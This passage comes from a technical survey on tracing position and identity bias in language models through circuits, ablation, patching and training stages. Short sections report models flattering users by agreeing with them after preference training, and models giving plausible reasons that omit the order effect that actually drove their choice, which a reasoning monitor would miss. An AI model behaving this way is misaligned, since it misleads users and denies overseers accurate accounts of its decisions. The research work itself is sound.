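Here $f_C$ is the circuit with fixed values in place of the missing components, and $f_G$ is the full model. This condition is much stronger than agreement on a sample, but it doesn't suit text well, because most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word, and swapping two résumés would usually move the input far outside a small region.

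*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovery method returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the examples. This would help with the unstable lists of bias heads described earlier, but a stable circuit can still be incomplete. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that interpretable networks built to replace parts of a model are also fragile to adversarial inputs. Attribution graphs rely on such a replacement, so they need testing on inputs chosen to expose disagreement between the replacement and the original model.

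### Connecting the searches

A study can use these methods in a loop. The researcher searches for a distorted pair, then patches it and similar pairs to find a candidate circuit. A second search looks for realistic pairs on which the circuit and the full model differ in $c$ or $p$. The researcher adds those pairs to the examples, traces the circuit again and repeats the search. In the example with poor résumés, the second round would show that the circuit needs components that respond to quality, and that a constant pull towards first place is the wrong explanation.

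Each round also fits the explanation more closely to the cases that the search happened to find. The pairs set aside for the final test should therefore include ordinary ones chosen at random. Otherwise the test can miss a circuit that keeps improving on strange cases while getting worse on common ones.

The loop is most likely to mislead when the search finds unusual inputs. An odd combination of details may activate a mechanism that ordinary prompts never use, much like the dormant pathway in the dispute over subspace patching. Model-written variations carry this risk even when they are fluent. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues' method produced a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but rare.

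Researchers can check for this by measuring the suspected components on ordinary pairs. If a head contributes 2.0 to $p$ on the pair from the search but only 0.05 on typical fragile pairs, it explains little beyond that unusual case. Researchers can also estimate how often the distortion occurs by sampling pairs from real use. If 3,000 random pairs contain no case with $|c|$ above 2 and $|p|$ above $|c|$, such cases probably make up less than 0.1% of that use (with 95% confidence). A search might still find one within minutes, but that would only show that the model can fail in this way, not how often it does.

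## Testing whether a claimed mechanism is the right one

Research of this kind often concludes that a specific mechanism is responsible, such as "these five heads cause the position bias". A reviewer can test this claim by checking how the position term $p$ and the content term $c$ change when researchers alter the model in different ways. Suppose that $p = 1.0$ and $c = -0.4$ on a set of résumé pairs, as in the earlier example, and that ablating the five heads lowers $p$ to 0.3.

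### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating the five heads tests whether they are *necessary* for the bias. In this case, 70% of the bias depends on them. Leaving the heads unchanged and replacing everything else tests whether they are *sufficient*.

Necessity alone is weak evidence because the model needs many components to give any sensible answer. Suppose a head signals that the answer should be a name, and ablating it lowers $p$ to 0.1 and moves $c$ to −0.04. Both terms have shrunk by 90%, so the head supports the whole comparison and has no special role in the bias. Ablating a true bias head should lower $p$ and leave $c$ roughly unchanged.

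Sufficiency alone is also weak evidence, because a model can contain pathways that it hardly uses. The five heads might give $p = 0.9$ by themselves, while ablating them in the full model lowers $p$ only from 1.0 to 0.95. In that case the heads can produce the bias, but the model is almost as biased without them.

Patching from the other résumé order detects only what differs between the orders, so it would rule out the head that signals "answer with a name". If patching all five heads moves the log-odds of candidate $a$ from 0.6 to −0.8, they account for 70% of the 2.0 gap. A head can pass this test and still seem unimportant under ablation if other heads compensate for its removal.

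### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can pass both tests and still omit such backup heads. It is *complete* if damage affects it in the same way as it affects the full model. For a circuit $C$, a full model $M$ and any set $K$ of the circuit's components, the difference

$$\left|\,p(C \setminus K) - p(M \setminus K)\,\right|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ ablated". Suppose the five heads alone reproduce $p = 1.0$ exactly. Ablating one of them lowers $p$ to 0.6 in the circuit but only to 0.9 in the full model, because two heads outside the circuit make up most of the loss. The gap of 0.3 shows that the circuit is incomplete. Five heads have only 32 subsets, so a researcher can test them all. A circuit of 80 heads has about $10^{24}$, and the researcher has to sample subsets or search for the worst one.

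A circuit is *minimal* if it has no superfluous parts. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ of the others for which

$$\left|\,p(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - p(C \setminus K)\,\right|$$

is large. The set $K$ is needed because two heads that do the same job both look superfluous until the researcher ablates one after the other.

As with faithfulness, researchers should run both tests on $c$ as well as on $p$.

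### Controls

The claimed set has to have a larger effect than random sets of five heads from the same layers. The probability that it does so for all $N$ random sets by chance is $1/(N+1)$. This probability is 9% for the ten random sets that Alam used for social bias, and it falls to 5% with 19 sets and 1% with 99. The calculation is valid only on new résumé pairs, because on the pairs used to select the heads, the claimed set would tend to have the largest effect even if all the measured effects were noise.

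The usual control for steering is a random vector of equal size, but this is a weak control. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/64, so the random vector barely changes any specific feature that later layers use. The difference between the model's activations on two unrelated résumé pairs is a stricter control because it contains variation that the model processes.

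An even stricter test is to compare the claimed direction with one for a different bias. In the judge models that Xu and colleagues studied, a direction for a different bias had nearly half the effect of the matching direction. If subtracting a direction for answer length lowers $p$ as much as subtracting the supposed position direction, the position direction has no specific connection to answer order.

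An intervention can seem to remove a bias when it has only damaged unrelated abilities, since a model that answers at random has no position bias. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues accepted a steering strength only if at least 93% of the judge's outputs were still valid and the ranking of the answers changed no more than it did after a comparable edit to the text. A study of hiring could require that $c$ stays the same on robust pairs and that the model still answers general questions correctly.

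The heads should also work on held-out résumé pairs and when the question is reworded. The evidence below suggests that many published circuits might fail under a new wording.

### Which methods find the right components

How the researcher found the five heads also matters. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the main methods for locating mechanisms on four open models in their benchmark, *MIB*. The tasks were recalling the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. For each method, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The table shows how far faithfulness was from 1 on average, so lower is better.

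| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
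| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark, though plain attribution patching did nearly as well and sometimes better. Methods that replaced components with values from a contrasting prompt beat those that used averages, partly because the benchmark tests circuits with contrasting prompts.

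Exact patching did surprisingly badly in Qwen, given that the other methods only approximate it. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. But exact patching also measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many at once. Zhang and Wang's correction to attribution patching has the same limitation, since it improves the estimate for each component but omits interactions between components. So the five heads with the largest individual effects need not be the best set of five, and the reviewer should ask for a test of the whole set.

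Whole components scored much worse than connections, partly because the benchmark counts all of an included head's outgoing connections toward size, relevant or not. The result still matters for a claim about five heads, because a head may send a position signal to one later head and do something unrelated elsewhere. In that case, the claim should name the connection.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark improved some results by averaging the scores of several methods, and by discarding connections whose effect changed sign when researchers resampled the data. The second approach did very well on the name task, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. It could also be a poor choice for preference distortion. Because $p$ changes sign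 between good and poor options, the connections behind this change might have unstable signs and be discarded. Running the search separately on good and poor pairs would avoid the problem.

*MIB* also compares methods for finding a variable inside an activation. One of its variables is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice list. To separate position from letter, Mueller and colleagues patched between questions that differed in both. For example, the correct answer might be fourth in the base question and second in the source question, which uses different letters. The model should then give the base question's second letter if the patched features carry the position, or the source question's answer letter if they carry the letter. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the prediction for position on the easier science questions.

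| Method | Gemma 2 2B: average over layers | Best layer | Llama 3.1 8B: average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76% | 88% | 74% | 84% |
| Selected dimensions of the activation | 63% | 80% | 69% | 82% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 54% | 70% | 55% | 67% |

Sparse autoencoder features did worse here than the plain dimensions of the activation. Distributed alignment search did best, but it has an advantage because it trains its directions on the measure the benchmark scores. Arad and colleagues report further gains from methods that transform the activation nonlinearly. Because an unrestricted transformation can provably make almost any algorithm fit, these gains need to be checked on networks with random weights.

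The benchmark, like the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, used only questions that the model answered correctly, so its results don't show whether a bias towards the first option acts through these features or through something else.

### Compensation by later layers

When a researcher ablates a component, later components may restore part of the lost effect. This is called *self-repair* or the *Hydra effect*. The 70% compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite is an example. With that much compensation, ablating a head that contributes 0.5 to $p$ would lower $p$ by only 0.15, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the head hardly matters.

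Some compensation can occur without backup heads. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the logits. If ablating a head makes the final vector 5% shorter, the rescaling enlarges every remaining contribution by about 5%.

To detect self-repair, a researcher can ablate the head twice, once as usual and once with all later components and the rescaling fixed at their original values. In this example, $p$ would fall by 0.15 in the ordinary run and by 0.5 in the fixed run, which measures the head's direct contribution. The fixed run also blocks any influence that the head normally has through later components, so a head that only passes them information about which résumé came first would show a large effect in the ordinary run and none in the fixed run.

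Self-repair also limits attempts to remove a bias. If a company silences the five heads and $p$ falls to 0.3, the remaining bias may come partly from components that were nearly inactive before.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

A claimed circuit can be faithful and still be one of many that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking for "either, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

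They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had 536 possible labellings of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

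The counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with unnecessary parts added. The number of explanations also fell when the networks had to compute several functions at once (up to four), and a language model computes far more functions than any of these networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy results may not carry over to larger models, but argue that any claim that the problem disappears at larger scales needs justification.

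Preference distortion has rival explanations of this kind. A model that selects the first position and then looks up the name there makes the same choices as one that directly raises the score of whichever name came first. Interchange interventions between prompts with different candidates could distinguish these two, but the XOR results suggest that some rival explanations could fit the results of every such test.

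Whether it matters that rival explanations fit the same evidence depends on what the explanation is for. An employer who wants to remove the bias needs to know whether silencing certain attention heads will work on new résumés, and two rival explanations may lead to the same prediction. A scientific claim about how the model reaches its choice is harder to defend if another explanation fits the evidence just as well.

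### Circuits that change with the data

More data cannot decide between explanations that fit equally well, but a simpler kind of instability comes from the sample itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts for each task 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using attribution patching with integrated gradients. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either:

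$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The index averaged 0.561 across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to about 89% shared connections.

The search settings mattered even more. When Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had to complete a range of years, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared three connections, for an index of 0.086.

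On the name and verb tasks in the same model, these circuits contained 3 to 25 connections and disagreed with the full model on roughly 70% to 80% of prompts. They fail the test of sufficiency, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that pass it. The results on the year task are more troubling, because most of those circuits disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of prompts and still overlapped little with one another.

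Circuits are unstable partly because a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of this effect was often about half the mean with exact patching and often larger than the mean with attribution patching. When the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 200 independent prompts has a standard error of about 3.5% of the mean, so this variation alone would not make the average unreliable. The instability probably comes from the cut-off, where many connections have similar scores and small changes decide which ones enter the circuit. A circuit could therefore keep its highest-scoring connections across resamples while those near the cut-off change. The Jaccard index would not show this because it counts all connections equally. For a claim about five heads, it would help to report how often each head appears across 100 resamples, since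 three might appear every time and the other two only half the time.

Better scoring can reduce this problem. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how integrated gradients weights its steps. The standard method multiplies the average slope along the path by the activation's total change. Their version multiplies each slope $g_k$ by the change that the activation $a$ makes during that step:

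$$\text{standard: } (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{revised: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the slope is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where the slope is 0. The standard score is 1 and the revised score is 2, which is more sensible because the activation changed only while the slope was 2. In tests on four models, circuits found from different samples using the revised scores overlapped with each other at least as much as those found using the standard scores, and often more.

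The revised scores did not help with changes of wording. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, patching the same circuit promoted plural verbs in one sentence and singular verbs in another. A repair for position bias could likewise have the opposite effect when an employer rephrases the question.

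By contrast, Méloux and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, higher than when they only resampled them. But they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, the task on which the two groups of templates were so distinct in GPT-2 small. They also derived their circuits from scores averaged over many prompts, which would hide differences between individual ones. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they seem, and a study of résumés should search for a circuit under each wording separately before pooling the wordings.

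Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also checked models trained to have few non-zero weights, which should have more compact circuits. The circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did the circuits for different tasks. The models may therefore have been reusing the same parts regardless of the task.

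Variation in faithfulness between prompts is less worrying. On one prompt, the faithfulness of a circuit with 31 connections was off by 0.27, and that of a larger circuit was off by about 80. Such extreme values mostly occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero. Faithfulness is a ratio that divides by this effect, so it became very large even though the circuit and the model gave similar outputs.

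### Repairs that work in the wrong place

Many papers support a claim about where a behaviour arises in a model by editing the supposed location and showing that the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed early on that this evidence can be misleading. They studied 652 facts in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact and layer, they measured how well restoring the layer's normal activation recovered the correct answer in a run with a corrupted prompt. They then edited the layer's weights to replace the fact with a false one.

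Edits to layer 6 succeeded 99% of the time on average, although the restoration test identified other layers for many facts. At layer 6, the correlation between editing success and the restoration result was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration result raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for the weak relationship may be that editing worked almost everywhere. Average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation to explain. However, they report similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task to resemble the restoration test as closely as possible. On that task, restoration results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

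Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, gave a clearer example with attention heads. An earlier team had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and steered them to make the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the results with those from steering 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did much better ($p$-value about $10^{-8}$), which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

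When training was then used to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning all layers. Of 24 heads drawn at random, 5 matched the full fine-tuning when edited alone, and probes had not identified any of the 5 as informative about truthfulness.

The first comparison was misleading because the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probe results also received poor steering vectors. A fair control has to give the random heads the best available edit too. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote. Studies of preference distortion also measure probabilities of fixed answers, so location might matter somewhat more for them, but Wang and Veitch warn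 against treating the slight advantage as rigorous evidence.

It makes sense that editing random heads works, because all heads write to the same residual stream. A trained edit can make almost any head write a useful vector, and later layers will use it whatever the head did before. If a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the first candidate, an edit anywhere downstream that subtracts 1.0 will remove the bias without changing the component that caused it.

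Reducing a bias by intervening at some point in the model therefore shows that intervening there works, not that the bias arises there. Ablation is somewhat better evidence than a trained edit, because it adds no newly learned signal. It is still ambiguous, because ablating a head that normally passes on the bias can reduce it as much as ablating the head that creates it. To trace the origin, the researcher has to show that the signal is absent before the claimed heads, is present after them, and follows from their inputs.

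### The strongest conclusion for each result

The conclusions in this table assume that the researcher measured the effect on new pairs and compared it with suitable controls.

| Result | Strongest conclusion | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the candidate's place from an activation | The activation contains the information | The model does not use it |
| Patching five heads from the other order moves the choice | The heads carry information that differs between the orders | Earlier components produce it |
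| Ablating the heads lowers $p$ and leaves $c$ unchanged | Part of the bias depends on these heads on such prompts | They only pass the bias on |
| Ablating the heads changes nothing | The model can produce the bias without them | They normally contribute, and others compensate |
| The heads alone reproduce $p$ and $c$ | They are sufficient, given what replaced the rest | Another circuit does equally well |
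| Steering along a direction changes the choice | The direction can control the choice | Ordinary prompts do not use it |
| The circuit is necessary, sufficient, complete and minimal | It is a good account of the behaviour on the tested prompts | A rival account fits too, or other wordings use other circuits |
| The same heads recur across resamples and wordings | The finding does not depend on one sample or template | The search method favours these heads for another reason |
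| A trained edit removes the bias | The edited place is an effective intervention point | The bias arises elsewhere |
| Ablating the claimed heads works better than the best edits of the same size elsewhere | The heads have a special role in the bias | They are a bottleneck and not the origin |

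## Closed models, long reasoning and the origin of bias in training

Yin and colleagues first described preference distortion in three models. Outsiders can't ablate or patch two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, because users can only send these models prompts and receive text.

### What prompts alone can establish

A researcher can estimate the content term $c$ and the position term $p$ from prompts alone. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reads preferences from the logits of open models and fits the same quantities to repeated choices in closed ones. For a pair of résumés, a researcher can run 300 queries in each order at temperature 1, convert the two shares into log-odds and apply the earlier formulas. If the model picks the first option about half the time in both orders, the standard error of $c$ and $p$ is about 0.08. If it picks the first option 98% of the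 time in both orders, the standard error is about 0.29. If it picks the first option 300 times out of 300, the researcher can conclude only that the log-odds are probably above 4.6.

A model's answers also vary when nothing in the prompt changes, so these experiments need a matched control. Huang and Zhang tested how eleven closed models react when a user objects to their answer. They replayed each conversation with and without the objection, changing nothing else. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers without any objection. A study of order effects can repeat each prompt with the order unchanged to measure how often the choice changes anyway.

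Prompt experiments can rule out some mechanisms, as the switch between good and poor options did for a constant pull towards first place. Huang and Zhang similarly found that models which gave way when a user asserted the opposite view were not the ones that gave way when a user merely disputed the answer. The two rankings of the models had an average correlation of −0.01, which is hard to reconcile with one general tendency to defer. (The correlation was higher when the models had to answer yes or no.)

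Prompts alone cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answer to every prompt. Patching a model's activations can show which mechanism it uses, but only the laboratories can do this to their closed models. DeepMind researchers patched Chinchilla, but they traced correct answers, not biased ones.

### When an open model can stand in

Researchers without access to a closed model can study an open one that behaves similarly. The behaviour should match pair by pair, since two models can have the same average bias for different reasons. Llama 3 8B switches from the first option to the second as quality falls, as GPT-4o-mini does, but one quality level later for both résumés and colours. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for studying the switch, but not for studying GPT-4o-mini's preference for the middle of three résumés, which Llama 3 8B does not share.

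Models that behave very similarly can still use different mechanisms, so the open model is best used to generate predictions about the closed one. If patching Llama suggests that the bias depends on the distance between the first résumé and the question, then adding neutral text between the résumés should also change $p$ in GPT-4o-mini, which a researcher can test with prompts. If $p$ does not change, the two models probably work differently.

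Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether bias mechanisms transfer between models. They compared bias directions in three open judge models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. Because the models' activations differ in dimension, the researchers projected them into a shared space of 1,024 dimensions and rotated them until the activations for 500 questions lined up as well as possible. They then measured the cosine between the models' directions for the same cue, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

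| Cue | Llama and Qwen | Llama and Gemma | Qwen and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| The answer has been carefully revised | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| The claims lack citations | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Directions from different models had cosines of 0.47 to 0.62 with each other. Random directions would have cosines near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while estimates within a single model had cosines above 0.91. Removing one model's direction from another model would therefore remove only 22% to 38% of the shift along the second model's own direction. The real overlap could be larger, because 500 questions can determine at most 500 of the 1,024 dimensions.

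It is less clear what the models share. The earlier steering tests suggested that part of each direction may simply change the score, whatever the cue. Two judges could share that part and still process the cue differently. Comparing Llama's direction for one cue with Qwen's direction for a different cue would show how much of the overlap is specific to the cue. The original comparison also did not include order, gender, race or names.

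An open model trained on a closed model's answers may also be a poorer stand-in for that model than its style suggests. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) found that models have more similar biases when they share pretraining than when they share finetuning data. Some of the models it compared had been tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and these still grouped mostly with their own base model.

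### Does reasoning reduce order and identity effects?

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they choose, so the logit difference at the final answer comes too late to show how they decided. Researchers can't always avoid this problem by turning reasoning off. Huang and Zhang, for example, could not turn it off for GPT-6 Astra.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) offers the cleanest comparison because it tested the same model, Qwen 3 4B, as a judge with and without reasoning. The tests included several irrelevant cues, such as the order of the answers and the identity attached to them. The model's consistency rose from 83–91% without reasoning to 91–94% with it, excluding tests of answer length, where it did worst. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of reasoning models also varied less with the position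 of the relevant document in a prompt, though this tests retrieval, not preference.

The reasoning judges in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), however, consistently favoured the last option, and the order of the options affected them much more on questions of human preference than of fact. The paper suggests that these models learn to treat later text as a more considered conclusion because their training examples end with the answer. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a similar bias, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

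*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with matched non-reasoning models from four families on 30 items that test for cognitive biases such as anchoring. The reasoning models' biases were slightly larger, by 0.031 on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074. With only 30 items, this is weak evidence in either direction.

Reasoning can also make order effects rarer but more extreme. Suppose that swapping the order moves one judge's verdict probability by 0.2 on every pair, while another judge reverses completely on 15% of pairs and doesn't move on the rest. The second has the smaller average shift (0.15 against 0.2) but the larger average squared shift (0.15 against 0.04). When Wang and colleagues measured judges' verdict probabilities in pairwise comparisons, leaving out the reasoning always reduced the average squared shift, even where it increased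 the average shift. Which measure matters depends on the use. In hiring, for example, a judge with a low average shift can still reject an applicant because of a complete reversal.

Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning brought an improvement for identity cues, but it disappeared under a stricter hiring instruction. Reasoning also made little difference to GPT-4.1 as a judge. Xu and colleagues tested it with unfavourable cues, only some of which concern identity. Under a strict grading prompt, these cues lowered its scores by an average of 0.36 points without written reasoning and 0.35 with it. Under a lenient prompt, they lowered scores by 0.745 without reasoning and 0.855 with it.

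Reasoning often helps with order effects, but the evidence covers few models, and hardly any of it separates $c$ from $p$. I wouldn't assume from these results that reasoning fixes preference distortion.

### Intervening on the reasoning

When a model reasons first, order can affect the choice by two routes. It can change the reasoning, and it can change how the model answers after a given piece of reasoning:

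$$P(a \mid \text{order}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{order})\, P(a \mid r, \text{order})$$

Here $r$ is the full text of the reasoning. It acts as a mediator, like a neuron or an attention head, but researchers can read and copy it without accessing the activations.

Suppose a model picks candidate $a$ 80% of the time when $a$ comes first and 40% when $b$ comes first. The researcher collects reasoning written with $b$ first, inserts it into the prompt with $a$ first, and lets the model give only its final answer. If the model now picks $a$ 45% of the time, 35 of the 40 percentage points between the two orders depend on the reasoning. The reasoning has to refer to the candidates by name, because "the first candidate" would mean the other candidate after the swap.

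Resampling can show where in the reasoning this happens. The researcher keeps the first $k$ sentences, lets the model finish the reasoning many times under each order, and computes

$$D_k = P(a \mid r_{1 \ldots k}, a \text{ first}) - P(a \mid r_{1 \ldots k}, b \text{ first}).$$

If $D_k$ starts at 0.4 and falls to nearly zero after five sentences, order has little influence beyond what those sentences already contain. The researcher can then patch activations in those sentences instead of at the final answer. Measuring $D_k$ this way takes a lot of compute, because 50 cut-off points with 100 continuations in each order would require 10,000 continuations for a single piece of reasoning.

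An inserted text can influence the answer just by being there, so the experiment needs control texts. Huang and Zhang inserted explanations into a model's earlier answer and then had a user disagree with it. On moral questions, filler text that claimed careful thought but gave no argument in many cases helped the model keep its answer nearly as much as a real explanation did. On arithmetic problems, a full derivation helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep a correct answer, but a derivation with one planted error also helped it keep a wrong one. It was uncertain whether correct derivations also helped on new problems. These texts were all in visible answers, and hidden reasoning may work differently.

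Closed models limit such experiments further. GPT-6 Astra returns its reasoning in encrypted form, so Huang and Zhang could attach it to a later request but could not read or edit it.

### Sound reasons that omit the cue

Reading a model's reasoning cannot replace intervening on it, because a model can give a sound reason for a choice that depends on the order of the options. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original machine learning study design and a tampered version, shown in both orders. They often picked the original in only one order. When the more capable models picked the original, they identified the real flaw in the tampered version in over 86% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92.0%, although it had one of the most visible position biases.

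A sound explanation therefore doesn't show that order had no effect. In the other order, the model either missed the same flaw or gave it less weight. Even when the final answer was right in both orders, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the original came second.

A monitor that searches the reasoning for explicit mentions of gender or race would also miss most of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because the models rarely mentioned those cues.

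### Which training stage creates the bias?

A circuit shows how a model computes a bias but not why the model learned it. Most chat models are trained in several stages. *Pretraining* teaches the model to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training, often by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Some models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

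Itzhak and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning by swapping tuning data between models. They tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as framing effects. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups, was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by tuning data, and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

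With a score of 0.104, the groups still overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which can itself produce order effects. Tuning also brought out biases that were barely visible in the base models. On one test of logical reasoning, the base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), but the tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. Most versions tuned on the other model's data kept the same direction of bias. So pretraining may determine how a model responds to tuning, even when the base model shows almost no bias.

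Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, traced a different kind of bias through the training stages of OLMo 3 7B. They gave the model 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and counted a bias when one answer made up more than 65% of 30 samples. They then put each request into 30 everyday scenarios to test whether the model still gave the same answer.

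| Stage | Requests with a bias | Bias survives rewording | Bias does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 35.8% | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all stages | 51.5% | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Preferences that persist when a prompt is reworded mostly come from pretraining, while later training stages add preferences tied to one wording. This may help explain why a model prefers one ordinary name to another, but the requests did not list options, so option order could not have affected the answers.

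Part of the increase may come from greater confidence. If a base model prefers one of two answers by 55% to 45%, multiplying its log-odds by four raises this to 69%, which crosses the 65% threshold without changing the preferred answer. Greater confidence can't explain all of the increase, since the least durable biases matched the base model's top answer only 20.7% of the time. For order effects, a general increase in confidence would multiply $c$ and $p$ by the same factor. The tuned model would look more biased in log-odds, but it would make the same choices at temperature 0. A comparison between stages should therefore report the ratio of $p$ to $c$ as well as their sizes.

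Two studies suggest that other tendencies come from preference training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3 7B agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it. The study then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teacher models. Each new model's rate of such agreement closely followed the logarithm of the ratio between its teachers' rates, with the rate of the teacher that supplied the preferred answers as the numerator. The same design could test order effects, using teachers with different position biases. Letter preferences, at least, can pass from a teacher to a student through unrelated data.

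*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct acquired a preference for harmless options at the DPO stage. A related reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages but did not acquire it. The Instruct model's preference data consisted of rankings of chat answers, while the Think model's consisted of rankings of reasoning quality, so the content of the data probably matters more than the training method.

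Position bias could also enter through the models that score answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds it in strong reward models and argues that they could pass it on to the models trained with them, but this finding doesn't show that the bias spreads. Training can also reduce it. The reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) initially favoured the second of two texts, and its share of choices for the first moved towards 50% during reinforcement learning. However, opposite biases for good and poor texts could still cancel out in that average.

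### Comparing base and tuned models from the inside

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) uses patching to look for the changes that tuning makes. Chaudhury ran Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers that people had ranked, copied the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time, and measured the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Middle layers had the largest effect, and four directions at layer 9 reproduced nearly all of that layer's effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment is localised and occupies only a few dimensions.

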